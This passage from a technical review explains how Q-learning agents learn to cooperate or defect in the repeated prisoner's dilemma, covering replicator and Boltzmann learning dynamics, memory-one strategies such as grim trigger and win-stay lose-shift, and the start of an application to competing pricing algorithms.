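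In Wunder and colleagues' simulation, agents make about 500 exploratory moves in the time an estimate takes to change. In one of Xu and Zhao's, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.00001, the number is only 0.0001. The small-step threshold would allow cooperation there for practically any g above 1, but cooperation appeared only once g reached about 1.6. Those agents also had a discount factor of 0.99, which affects learners with larger steps. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, the number is about one. That is too few to guarantee that chance averages out, although their formula still came close to the simulated share of cooperation.

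## Which equations describe Q-learning in games, and what do they leave out?

The best-known equation for Q-learning in games is older than the ε-greedy equations and applies to Boltzmann exploration. It updates the value estimates for both actions at the same rate, although an ordinary learner updates only the estimate for the action it plays. In the standard game, the equation predicts that two learners will be defecting most of the time within a few hundred rounds, but ordinary Q-learners with the same settings can cooperate for millions of rounds first.

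### Replicator dynamics

The equation comes from evolutionary game theory. Imagine a large population in which some members always cooperate and the rest always defect, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Under replicator dynamics, an action spreads in proportion to its payoff advantage over the population's average. If x is the share that cooperates, r(C) and r(D) are the average payoffs of the two actions, and r̄ is the average over everyone, then

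dx/dt = x[r(C) − r̄] = x(1 − x)[r(C) − r(D)].

We can also read x as one agent's probability of cooperating, and give its opponent a separate probability y. As before, defecting in the standard game pays 1 + y more on average than cooperating, so

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + y).

Cooperation declines whatever the opponent does, though slowly when x is close to 0 or 1.

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) connected this equation with learning. It started from a theory that Bush and Mosteller published in the 1950s, in which a payoff directly changes the probability of the action that earned it. Cross learning, which *Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) sets out, is a simple rule of this type. If the agent cooperates and receives r, its x rises by θ(1 − x)r, where θ is a small step size. If it defects and receives r, its x falls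 by θxr. For example, with x = 0.6 and θ = 0.05, a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation raises x to 0.66, while a payoff of 5 for exploiting the opponent lowers it to 0.45.

The agent makes the first change with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x. On average, x therefore changes by

xθ(1 − x)r(C) − (1 − x)θx r(D) = θx(1 − x)[r(C) − r(D)],

which is the replicator equation with θ as its speed. Börgers and Sarin gave conditions under which the learning process follows that equation as the steps become very small. A Cross learner also gets little experience of an action it rarely plays, but this does no harm, because the factor x(1 − x) ends up in front of both payoffs. In Q-learning the two factors don't match.

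### The Boltzmann Q-learning equation

Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, extended the connection to Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration. The derivation in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) gives, for an agent that plays action i with probability x(i),

dx(i)/dt = (α/τ) x(i)[r(i) − Σ x(k)r(k)] − α x(i) Σ x(k) ln[x(i)/x(k)],

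where both sums run over all the agent's actions k, and r(i) is the average payoff of action i against the opponent's current mix.

The first term is the replicator equation, multiplied by α/τ. The second term comes from exploration. It makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely, and it is zero when the agent plays every action equally often. Tuyls and colleagues compared the two terms to selection and mutation in a population, where mutation keeps bringing back types that selection has almost removed.

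*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) calls the first term exploitation and says it basically moves both players towards higher utility, but in the prisoner's dilemma it moves them towards lower utility. Two agents that each cooperate 90% of the time average 2.89 a round in the standard game, and without the exploration term their average would eventually fall to 1.

For the standard game, the equation becomes

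dx/dt = (α/τ) x(1 − x)[τ ln((1 − x)/x) − (1 + y)].

We can derive this from the gap between the estimates, G = Q(D) − Q(C). Under Boltzmann exploration, G always equals τ ln((1 − x)/x). Suppose both estimates move at rate α towards the average payoffs of their actions. The difference between those payoffs is 1 + y, so

dG/dt = α[(1 + y) − G].

A discount factor would add the same future value to both estimates, so it would cancel out. Each small increase in G lowers x by x(1 − x)/τ times that increase, and multiplying this rate by the rate at which G changes gives the equation above. The learning rate α affects only the speed, so if it doubles, the agents follow the same path in half the time.

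### Where the equation comes to rest

An agent's x stops changing when G = 1 + y, which means that

x = 1/(1 + exp((1 + y)/τ)).

This is a smoothed best response to y. If both agents have the same temperature and both are at rest, then x = y and

x = 1/(1 + exp((1 + x)/τ)).

| Temperature τ | Probability of cooperating at rest |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.46 |

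Economists call such a pair of choices a logit equilibrium, or logit quantal response equilibrium. Each player responds imperfectly to a correct view of how the other behaves. *Reinforcement learning in games* (Leslie, 2004), a thesis, uses the broader term "Nash distribution" for the equilibrium between players who maximise their expected payoff plus a bonus for mixing their actions. The temperature sets the size of the bonus, and the Boltzmann rule results when the bonus is proportional to entropy, a measure of how evenly the player mixes.

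At τ = 1, both agents cooperate in about 5% of rounds, and each earns about 1.63 on average. They earn more than the Nash equilibrium payoff of 1 only because they make so many mistakes. In this equation, cooperation comes only from noise in the agents' choices, and it disappears as the temperature τ falls.

Kianercy and Galstyan proved that the agents must end up at a resting point whenever both temperatures are above zero. If we plot ln(x/(1 − x)) for each agent, the equations shrink the area of any region of starting points at a constant rate. A repeating cycle would enclose a region whose area never changed, so no cycle is possible. The prisoner's dilemma has only one resting point, so every path leads to it. We can check this for the standard game, where a change of 0.1 in one agent's probability of cooperating changes the other's smoothed best response by less than 0.04 at any temperature,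 so successive changes die out.

Wunder and colleagues found that ε-greedy learners in a prisoner's dilemma may never settle. Kianercy and Galstyan attributed the difference to the abrupt switch that an ε-greedy agent makes when its greedy action changes. But their equation differs from ordinary Q-learning in another way.

### The hidden assumption

The derivation let both estimates move at rate α, as if the agent updated both in every round. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent updates only the estimate for the action it plays, so the average rates are αx for Q(C) and α(1 − x) for Q(D). Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, point out that Tuyls and colleagues made this assumption without stating it. Kaisers and Tuyls identified the problem in 2010, but some later papers used the equation without mentioning the problem. Goll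 and colleagues include Kianercy and Galstyan among these, which is a little unfair, because Kianercy and Galstyan do say that their agent samples its actions for a while before updating all its estimates together, and they warn in a footnote about actions that an agent rarely plays.

The assumption can even change the direction of learning. A myopic agent (γ = 0) with τ = 1 cooperates 90% of the time when its Q(C) is 2.2 above its Q(D). If its opponent also cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating yields an average reward of 2.7 and defecting yields 4.6. The table shows how fast Q(D) gains on Q(C) at three levels of the estimates.

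| Q(C) | Q(D) | Gain per round if both update | Gain per round in ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.1α | 2.25α |
| 2.7 | 0.5 | 4.1α | 0.41α |
| 1.1 | −1.1 | 4.1α | −0.87α |

The equation gives the same result in every row because it depends only on the agents' probabilities, which don't change between rows. In ordinary Q-learning, the level of the estimates also matters. In the second row, Q(C) is already correct and only Q(D) has to change, but the agent updates Q(D) only when it defects, which is one round in ten. In the last row, both estimates are too low, Q(D) by far more. Q(C) still rises faster because the agent updates it nine times as often, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate.

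At low temperatures the disagreement becomes very large. Suppose two myopic agents with α = 0.01 and τ = 0.1 are cooperating, with Q(C) = 3 and Q(D) = 1. If both estimates moved at rate α, defection would overtake cooperation after about 70 rounds. Ordinary learners would each defect by chance only once in about 500 million rounds, and each defection would raise Q(D) by 1% of the remaining distance to 5. Their cooperation would last roughly a billion rounds.

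### Algorithms that do fit the equation

The equation does describe some modified forms of Q-learning, which use different methods to make the estimates update at the same speed. The counterfactual update does this directly, but the agent must know what reward its other action would have earned.

The individual Q-learning of Leslie and Collins (2005), in a paper of that name, *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, needs only the agent's own payoff. The agent still updates just the action it has played, but divides the step by the probability of playing it:

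Q(a) ← Q(a) + (α/π(a))[r − Q(a)],

where π(a) is that probability. An agent that cooperates 5% of the time makes steps twenty times as large when it does cooperate, so on average Q(C) moves as fast as it would if the agent updated it in every round. The step can become too large, however. With α = 0.01 and π(a) = 0.001, it would be ten times the distance to the payoff. Leslie suggests capping α at the smallest of the choice probabilities, so that an update never overshoots.

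When both estimates update at the same speed, they average over the same period of the opponent's play, so defection must eventually have the higher estimate, as in fictitious play.

Leslie and Collins let the learning rate shrink over time and proved that the agents' strategies converge to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player games where both players always receive the same payoff. The prisoner's dilemma is neither, but every path of its equation converges to a single resting point, which is what this type of proof requires.

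Kaisers and Tuyls developed frequency-adjusted Q-learning in 2010 in response to the mismatch they had found. According to Goll and colleagues, Kaisers and Tuyls changed the algorithm to fit the equation rather than changing the equation, arguing that the new version had better and more stable outcomes. The adjustment multiplies α by β/π(a), or by 1 if that ratio is above 1, where β is a constant below 1. If an agent plays both actions with probability above β, both estimates move at the same average rate, αβ. If the probability of an action is below β, the correction is incomplete. With β = 0.01, an agent that cooperates once in 1,000 rounds updates Q(C) at only a tenth of the average rate of Q(D), so part of the original lag remains.

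Bauer and colleagues note that nobody has proved that frequency-adjusted Q-learning follows the equation. In their simulations, it approached the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and in small games such as rock–paper–scissors. When they extended rock–paper–scissors to five and then nine actions, some runs no longer approached the equilibrium. Other learning rates might have fixed this, but without a proof it is hard to know which. They also modified Cross learning by adding a constant pull towards a fixed mix of actions, and proved that the modified rule follows a version of the replicator equation with mutation. This rule converged more slowly than frequency-adjusted Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma, but it still converged with nine actions.

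A third approach is to learn in batches, which Barfuss, Donges and Kurths analysed in 2019. The agents play K rounds without changing their probabilities of choosing each action. Each agent then averages the rewards it received from each action and updates its estimate for every action it tried. With K = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning. In a large batch an agent almost always tries both actions, so it updates each estimate once, even if it played one action much more often than the other. According to Goll and colleagues, the equation fits well when K is between about 1,000 and 10,000, but not when K is smaller.

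### Cooperation that only looks stable

Goll and colleagues kept the ordinary algorithm and changed the equation. In their model, each estimate changes every round by its expected amount. The formula is the same as in the small-step equations for ε-greedy learners, except that the action probabilities come from the Boltzmann rule. The model has to track all four estimates because agents with the same action probabilities can learn in different directions.

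They compared it with simulations of the standard game at α = 0.01 and τ = 1. In one run with γ = 0.8, the agents' estimates started near zero, and their initial probabilities of cooperating were 0.9 and 0.7. The pair soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million rounds. Cooperation then collapsed, and one agent defected almost all the time for a long period before both began to oscillate indefinitely. The standard equation predicts that a pair with these starting probabilities will reach the logit equilibrium within a few hundred rounds.

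Goll and colleagues call the cooperative phase metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time but isn't a resting point. Unbroken cooperation at γ = 0.8 takes Q(C) towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, while Q(D) stays low because the agent hardly ever defects. If Q(C) is 13 higher than Q(D), the agent defects only once in about 440,000 rounds. Each defection then moves Q(D) just 1% of the way towards 17 (the payoff of 5 plus 0.8 × 15 in future value), so it takes several before the agent defects noticeably more often. With γ = 0, Q(C) approaches only 3. A lead of 3 at the same temperature means a defection about once in 21 rounds, so cooperation wears away quickly.

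The agent adds future value to an action's estimate only when it plays that action, so a high γ lets the favoured action's estimate get much further ahead of the neglected one's.

Starting estimates matter for the same reason. When Goll and colleagues started both estimates around 25, the highest value that γ = 0.8 allows, the long cooperative phases did not occur. Both estimates then have to fall, and the estimate for the action the agent favours falls faster, so neither action gets a large lead. High starting estimates helped Banchio and Mantegazza's ε-greedy learners cooperate, but those learners needed only a tiny lead to play an action 95% of the time.

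If the two agents start identical, the deterministic model keeps them identical, and cooperation can last even longer. For a pair that starts with a cooperation probability of 0.9, Goll and colleagues give the time to reach the resting point as 40 million steps in one place and four billion in another. The lower figure fits their equations better. Q(D) starts at −1.1 and Q(C) cannot exceed 15, so Q(C)'s lead takes roughly 50 or 60 million steps to disappear.

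In the model, this cooperation must eventually end. A Boltzmann learner always plays both actions with some probability, so an estimate stops changing only when it equals the action's true value against the opponent's current behaviour. At that point, the estimate for defection exceeds the estimate for cooperation by 1 + y, so the only resting point is the logit equilibrium. The ε-greedy learners, by contrast, could rest on the boundary where their two estimates are equal.

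### Oscillations at high discount factors

The new model has the same resting point as the old equation for any γ, with each agent cooperating about 23% of the time at τ = 1. But γ determines whether the agents stay there. With γ = 0, all pairs in both the simulations and the model eventually ended up near this point. With γ = 0.8, pairs that started with even slightly different probabilities of cooperating ended up oscillating instead.

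Goll and colleagues located the change at γ ≈ 0.75. Below that value, a small difference between the agents dies away as they spiral in towards the resting point. Above it, the difference grows, and they spiral outwards until they settle into a loop. Mathematicians call this sudden change a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. "Supercritical" means that the loop is stable and grows out of the resting point as γ passes the threshold.

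This happens because Q(C) lags behind Q(D). Suppose an agent is at the resting point and its opponent starts cooperating 10 percentage points more often. With γ = 0, the agent's Q(D) should eventually rise by 0.4 and its Q(C) by 0.3. With γ = 0.8, the increases should be 2 and 1.9. The gap should widen by only 0.1 in both cases. But the agent defects 77% of the time, so it updates Q(D) more than three times as often as Q(C). Until Q(C) catches up, the gap is too wide, and the excess is much larger when γ is 0.8.

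The agent therefore defects too much, which lowers its opponent's payoffs. The opponent's Q(D) falls first, again because it defects more often than it cooperates, so it cooperates even more. This reinforces the original change, which reverses only when the lagging estimates catch up.

One simulated run at γ = 0.8 shows this far from the resting point. The agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, and the second was soon defecting almost all the time. Against this opponent, the first agent's estimates approached 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so it cooperated in about 27% of rounds. This raised the second agent's Q(D) to about 10.4. Its Q(C) should have risen to 9.1, but the agent cooperated so rarely that the rise took most of the first 70,000 rounds. When the second agent began to cooperate more, the first agent's Q(D) rose sharply and its cooperation dropped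 to almost nothing. The two had swapped roles, and they kept swapping at shorter intervals.

The model's threshold depends on the temperature. By the same stability test, it is about 0.45 at τ = 0.5 and 0.64 at τ = 0.3, while at τ = 10 the resting point is stable for every γ below 1. For strictly myopic learners in the standard game, the resting point is stable at every temperature. Kianercy and Galstyan, who studied learners with γ = 0, were therefore right about where such pairs end up in the small-step limit, but not about how they get there or how long it takes. Their explanation for the ε-greedy results is incomplete, because Boltzmann learners have no abrupt switch and can still fail to settle when γ is high.

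The deterministic model matches the general timescale of the simulations but cannot predict when a particular pair will stop cooperating, because that depends on a few rare chance events. Goll and colleagues suggest adding a noise term to account for them. They also advise experimenters to record every estimate as well as the agents' behaviour, because the agents' choices hardly change during a long cooperative phase and only the slow rise of Q(D) shows that the phase will end. In some of their runs with γ = 0.8, the agents still appeared to have settled on mutual cooperation after 100,000 rounds.

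## What changes when learners remember the last round and value the future?

Two learners that remember the last round and give enough weight to future payoffs can learn to punish defection, which makes cooperating the better choice for each of them. They need both abilities, because an agent without foresight can observe a punishment but gives it no weight, and an agent without memory cannot make its next move depend on what the opponent did.

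### Memory without foresight

An agent that remembers one round distinguishes four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is its own move. For each state, it estimates the value of cooperating and the value of defecting. For example, Q(CC, D) is its estimate of the value of defecting after mutual cooperation. The agent updates these eight estimates with the general Q-learning rule.

Suppose γ = 0 and the opponent follows a fixed strategy. After any history, the opponent cooperates with some probability q, which might be high after CC and zero after CD. In the standard game, defecting earns 1 + q more on average than cooperating, just as without memory. Even if the opponent always punishes a defection, the punishment comes a round later, and an agent with γ = 0 doesn't include that round in its estimates.

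With γ = 0, the agent updates the pair of estimates for each history without using the other three pairs, so it behaves like four memoryless learners taking turns, one for each history. Two such agents can still end up cooperating by accident, as memoryless learners do, but memory gives them no reason to cooperate.

When γ is above 0, the update for each move includes the value of the situation it leads to. Defecting on a cooperator leads to DC instead of CC. If the opponent responds differently to DC than to CC, defecting now changes what the agent can earn next.

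### Which strategies can two learners settle on?

An agent that remembers one round has 16 possible deterministic strategies, because it can cooperate or defect after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. Four of these strategies matter most here.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
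| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |

A grim-trigger player cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection ends cooperation until both players happen to cooperate in the same round. A player using win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected. It therefore cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

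To test whether two learners can settle on a strategy, we assume both already follow it and work out the true long-run value of each move after each history. If the strategy's own move has the higher value after every history, neither learner has a reason to change. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) applies this test to all 16 cases in which both players use the same strategy. Only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift passed over a range of discount factors. *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games* (Meylahn and Janssen, 2021) uses computer algebra to check all 256 pairs, including those in which the players differ, and finds no others.

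Geng and colleagues then proved that any strategy that passes the test is stable in the small-step equations for ε-greedy learners, meaning that the learners' estimates return to their old values after a slight disturbance.

### The conditions for stable cooperation

The conditions are simplest in the donation game, with cost c and benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 3.

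Suppose both agents play grim trigger and never explore. After CC, an agent that cooperates earns b − c in every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total. If it defects, it earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better when

(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, or γ > c/b.

In the example, γ must be above 1/3. After the other three histories, the opponent will defect whatever the learner does, so cooperating would only lower the learner's payoff by c, and the learner's best move is to defect too.

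Under win-stay lose-shift, the punishment lasts one round. An agent that defects after CC earns b. Both agents then defect once and earn nothing, and in the round after that they both cooperate again. From the third round on, the agent is in the same position as if it had never defected, so we need to compare only two rounds:

(b − c) + γ(b − c) > b, or γ > c/(b − c).

Here γ must be above 1/2. The same comparison applies after DD, because both agents are due to cooperate then too. After CD or DC, the opponent is about to defect, and an agent that also defects loses nothing and returns to cooperation sooner.

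At γ = 0.9, cooperating after mutual cooperation (CC) is worth 20 under both grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift. Defecting is worth 3 under grim trigger but 19.2 under win-stay lose-shift, because the punishment is milder. If the benefit b is less than twice the cost c, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation under win-stay lose-shift.

For other payoffs, Usui and Ueda show that grim trigger is stable when γ > (T − R)/(T − P) and win-stay lose-shift is stable when γ > (T − R)/(R − P). In the standard game these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Win-stay lose-shift is never stable there because a defector gains 2 at once and loses 2 a round later, so any discounting makes the loss smaller than the gain.

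### Why tit-for-tat fails

Two agents playing tit-for-tat also cooperate and punish defection, but the strategy fails the test because it is not the best reply to itself after every history. In the donation game, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player costs c now and brings b in the next round, whatever happened before. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting after every history if γ is above c/b, including histories after which tit-for-tat defects, and worse after every history if γ is below c/b. Geng and colleagues found that the difference between the values of cooperating and defecting is the same after all four histories, at (γb − c)/(1 − γ²) when exploration is negligible. A learner facing tit-for-tat thus moves to always cooperating or always defecting.

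In the standard game, alternating between defection and cooperation can also be the best reply to tit-for-tat, because it yields an average payoff of 2.5 per round. By Usui and Ueda's formulas, always defecting is best when γ is below 1/4, alternating is best when γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperating is best when γ is higher.

Tit-for-tat did appear briefly when Geng and colleagues had agents choose among whole strategies instead of individual moves. The population first moved to always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat. It then cycled among three strategies, with cooperation close to 100%.

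### How exploration affects grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift

Exploration makes a threat less reliable, because a cooperative opponent sometimes defects and a punishing one sometimes cooperates. The next table applies Geng and colleagues' formulas to the example with b = 3 and c = 1.

| ε | Grim trigger is stable for γ between | Win-stay lose-shift is stable for γ above |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.50 |
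| 0.1 | 0.39 and 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 and 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 and 0.99 | No value |

Grim trigger fails when agents care too much about the future, because they learn to cooperate after a defection. Suppose both agents are defecting and one considers cooperating, which lowers its payoff by 1. The opponent cooperates by chance in the same round with probability ε/2, which would restart cooperation. The agent would then expect about 2/ε rounds of cooperation, each worth 2, before the opponent's next chance defection. For a very patient agent, the expected gain is (ε/2) × (2/ε) × 2 = 2, which is more than the loss of 1, so it learns to cooperate.

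Even where grim trigger is stable, it produces little cooperation. Once one agent has defected, the pair can cooperate again only if both explore at the same time. Mutual cooperation occurs in a fraction ε/4 of all rounds, or 2.5% at ε = 0.1, the same as for memoryless ε-greedy learners with α = 1. At the same exploration rate, two win-stay lose-shift players both cooperate in about 82% of rounds. After a chance defection, they both defect once and then return to cooperation together, which memoryless learners often fail to do.

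An agent that explores too little can also learn the wrong strategy, because memory doesn't remove the frozen estimates that drive cooperation between memoryless learners. Usui and Ueda trained a single Q-learner against a fixed grim-trigger player, with T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. At γ = 0.2, below the threshold of 0.4, the learner should have learned to always defect, but it learned grim trigger instead. After its first defection the opponent never cooperated again, so the learner updated Q(CC, D) only once and never learned the value of defecting after mutual cooperation. When they made the opponent err 1% of the time, the pair sometimes returned to mutual cooperation and the learner correctly learned to defect.

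### A route from defection to cooperation

Always defecting is also stable, at any discount factor, so these conditions don't determine which strategy two learners will reach. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives starting estimates from which learners provably move from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift. Its example is the investment game with g = 1.8, γ = 0.6 and α = 0.1. At this discount factor, permanent mutual defection is worth 5 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 9.

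Both agents start out favouring defection after every history, and the previous round was DD. Without exploration, learning goes through three phases:

1. The agents keep defecting, and Q(DD, D) falls towards 5. Q(DD, C) stays where it started, so if that was above 5, cooperation eventually has the higher estimate after DD.
2. The agents now cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Q(CC, D) moves towards 6.5, the value of alternating. If Q(CC, C) started above 6.5, cooperation takes the lead after CC as well.
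3. The agents cooperate in every round, and Q(CC, C) rises towards 9. They still defect after CD and DC, so they have arrived at win-stay lose-shift.

The starting estimates must be optimistic, but only within limits. In the example, Q(DD, C) must start between 5 and 6.5, Q(CC, C) must start between 6.5 and 9, and Q(DD, D) must start below Q(CC, C). When Bertrand and colleagues broke any one of their conditions, the agents did not reach win-stay lose-shift. The time each phase takes is proportional to 1/α.

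They also proved that if α and ε are small enough, agents that explore reach a cooperative strategy with high probability, which may be win-stay lose-shift or the alternating pattern of the second phase. To see how small the rates must be, they ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each combination of α and ε. Cooperation was more common when both were low. A small α helps because each exploratory move shifts the estimates only slightly, so a few such moves are unlikely to give the wrong action the higher estimate.

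No pair cooperated when the agents chose the non-greedy action 20% of the time, which is ε = 0.4 by the definition used here. Bertrand and colleagues attribute this to win-stay lose-shift becoming unstable. But by Geng and colleagues' formula, it should still be stable at that exploration rate for any γ above 0.38, and γ was 0.6. The agents may instead have explored too much to get through the three phases in 2,000 rounds.

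A bigger limitation is that the two agents share one table of estimates. Without exploration, they therefore always make the same move after CC and after DD, so neither ever cooperates alone, as can happen when each agent has its own table. Bertrand and colleagues say that their proofs depend on the shared table.

### Random fluctuations

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2022) studied agents with separate tables that learned by Expected SARSA. This close relative of Q-learning values the next situation by averaging over the agent's own choices, including exploratory ones, instead of taking the highest estimate. The payoffs were R = 1 and P = 0, with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 in one game and T = 1.25 and S = −0.25 in the other. The discount factor was 0.99 in most experiments.

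If only the starting point is random and each agent jumps straight to its best reply to the other's current strategy, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of strategies lead to win-stay lose-shift, whatever the payoffs. Agents that moved their estimates only part of the way in each update reached win-stay lose-shift much more often. When α and ε were both below about 0.1, 40–50% of random starting estimates led to it.

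They then restored the randomness by having the agents learn in batches of a few thousand rounds, whose average results still varied by chance. With α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the share of pairs playing win-stay lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%. If anything, the comparison understates the effect of randomness, because at such a high α without it, more than half of the starting estimates led to permanent defection.

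Random variation can move a pair out of any of the three stable strategies. The shares of pairs playing always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share playing win-stay lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay lose-shift withstands the variation best, so pairs gradually end up playing it. Memoryless ε-greedy learners gradually end up defecting instead.

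Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern with b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.999 and batches of 64 rounds. Their agents first favoured defection after every history, then moved to win-stay lose-shift. They also showed that the random variation in each update shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In a different game, Stag Hunt, agents that learned from larger batches took longer to escape from mutual defection.

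High cooperation can take a long time to appear. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents needed on the order of a million rounds when they updated after every round, and about a tenth as many when they updated in batches. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that Sandholm and Crites saw little cooperation between two learners with memory because their experiments were too short and had too little exploration.

### When cooperation outlasts defection

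If α and ε stay constant, no pair settles permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore asked when Q-learners with one round of memory spend more time in cooperative strategies than in defection. They reasoned that a pair stays in a strategy longer when its estimates for the two actions are further apart, because random variation then takes longer to reverse their order. The history after which the two estimates are closest matters most.

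We can work this out for the donation game with rare exploration. When both agents always defect, defecting is ahead by c after every history. Under win-stay lose-shift, the smallest gap is γ(b − c) − c, after CC and DD. The second gap is larger than the first when

γ > 2c/(b − c),

which is twice the threshold for win-stay lose-shift to be stable at all. For general payoffs the condition becomes γ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P). The table compares the thresholds for several of the games discussed above, again with rare exploration.

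| Game | Grim trigger is stable | Win-stay lose-shift is stable | Win-stay lose-shift has the larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | γ > 0.5 | Never | Never |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | γ > 0.33 | γ > 0.5 | Never |
| Barfuss and Meylahn, T = 1.5 | γ > 0.33 | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.7 |
| Donation game, b = 5, c = 1 | γ > 0.2 | γ > 0.25 | γ > 0.5 |
| Investment game, g = 1.8 | γ > 0.11 | γ > 0.13 | γ > 0.25 |

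In the example with b = 3 and c = 1, two learners can settle on win-stay lose-shift when γ is above 0.5, but they should spend more time defecting at any discount factor. The experiments by Bertrand, Barfuss, Geng and their colleagues all used games and discount factors that meet the stricter condition, so their high rates of cooperation may not carry over to games with a stronger temptation to defect.

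Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full formula, which also includes ε, on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. For each combination, they ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds from different starting estimates. The formula scored about 0.9 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. It was better at predicting whether mutual defection would fill most rounds (about 0.95) than whether mutual cooperation would (0.6 to 0.7). Near the threshold, only one agent defected in many rounds. Pairs hardly ever played grim trigger.

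The formula is a rule of thumb because it ignores differences in how much the estimates fluctuate under each strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that if α is small enough, the agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. But at γ = 0.8 the proof requires α to be below about 0.00003, while their main simulations use 0.1 to 0.2.

### The learning rate when agents have memory

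For memoryless learners, a lower learning rate α can help or hurt cooperation, depending on the exploration rule. For learners with memory and ε-greedy exploration, a low α mostly helps, as long as the discount factor γ is high enough for cooperation to be stable. Bertrand and colleagues' agents cooperated more often at low α, and so did Barfuss and Meylahn's agents when the only randomness was in the starting estimates.

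This advantage seems to lie in reaching cooperation from a given starting point. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula for the long run doesn't contain α, and its accuracy hardly changed between α = 0.1 and α = 0.2. In their simulations, α mainly affected how long a pair took to forget its starting estimates. When α and ε were both very low, even 200 million rounds were often too few for this. In Barfuss and Meylahn's batch experiments, a higher α also made cooperation appear sooner, though in some cases it lowered the final level. A low α therefore helps learners stay on a path to cooperation, but it can keep a pair defecting for longer.

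Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result in *Emergence of cooperation in two-agent repeated games with reinforcement learning*, which maps the outcomes for different values of α and γ. When α was low and γ was high, two Q-learners kept cooperating at a high level, and both acted much like win-stay lose-shift players. Otherwise they ended up defecting.

Foresight can also support cooperation in larger groups, where agents may not meet the same partner again. In one of Geng and colleagues' models, each agent has a good or bad reputation, which a partner sees with probability q. Cooperating only with partners who have a good reputation is stable when γq > c/b, because a good reputation brings future help only if others can see it. In another model, agents on a network play in groups of k, and defection can damage a shared environment that multiplies contributions by 2.8 when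 healthy and 1.2 when degraded. Full cooperation is stable when k < 2.8 + 1.6γ, so even very patient agents can sustain it only in groups of up to four. The simulations of both models used only α = 0.1, so they are evidence that γ matters but do not test the effect of the learning rate.

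## Do the findings carry over to pricing algorithms and to people?

The findings carry over well to simulated markets. Sellers that learn only from their own profits can keep prices high for a long time, and prices fall if the sellers also learn what their other prices would have earned. The findings carry over less well to people, who cooperate in games where a myopic Q-learner almost never would.

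### Sellers in a prisoner's dilemma

Two competing sellers can each gain by taking customers from the other, but both earn less if both try. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm can make 3 or 4 units.

| | Other firm makes 3 | Other firm makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes 3 | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
| Firm makes 4 | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

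Every profit here is 15 more than the matching payoff in the standard game. If two myopic learners' starting estimates were also 15 higher, they would therefore behave just as they do in that game. But the outcome now also affects buyers, who pay 6 instead of 4 when both firms cooperate by making only 3 units.

This is a small case of Cournot competition, the setting of Waltman and Kaymak's 2008 simulations. Their Q-learners usually cooperated only partially, which firms can do when they have many quantities to choose from.

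When firms choose prices instead, the dilemma can be sharper, because the cheaper seller may take the whole market. Banchio and Mantegazza give an example with two possible prices, 0.5 and 2. The number of units buyers want is 3 minus the lower price, and they split their purchases equally if the prices match. If both sellers charge 2, they sell one unit between them and earn 1 each. If both charge 0.5, they sell 2.5 units between them and earn 0.625 each. If only one charges 0.5, it sells all 2.5 units and earns 1.25 while the other earns nothing, so charging 0.5 is the dominant action.

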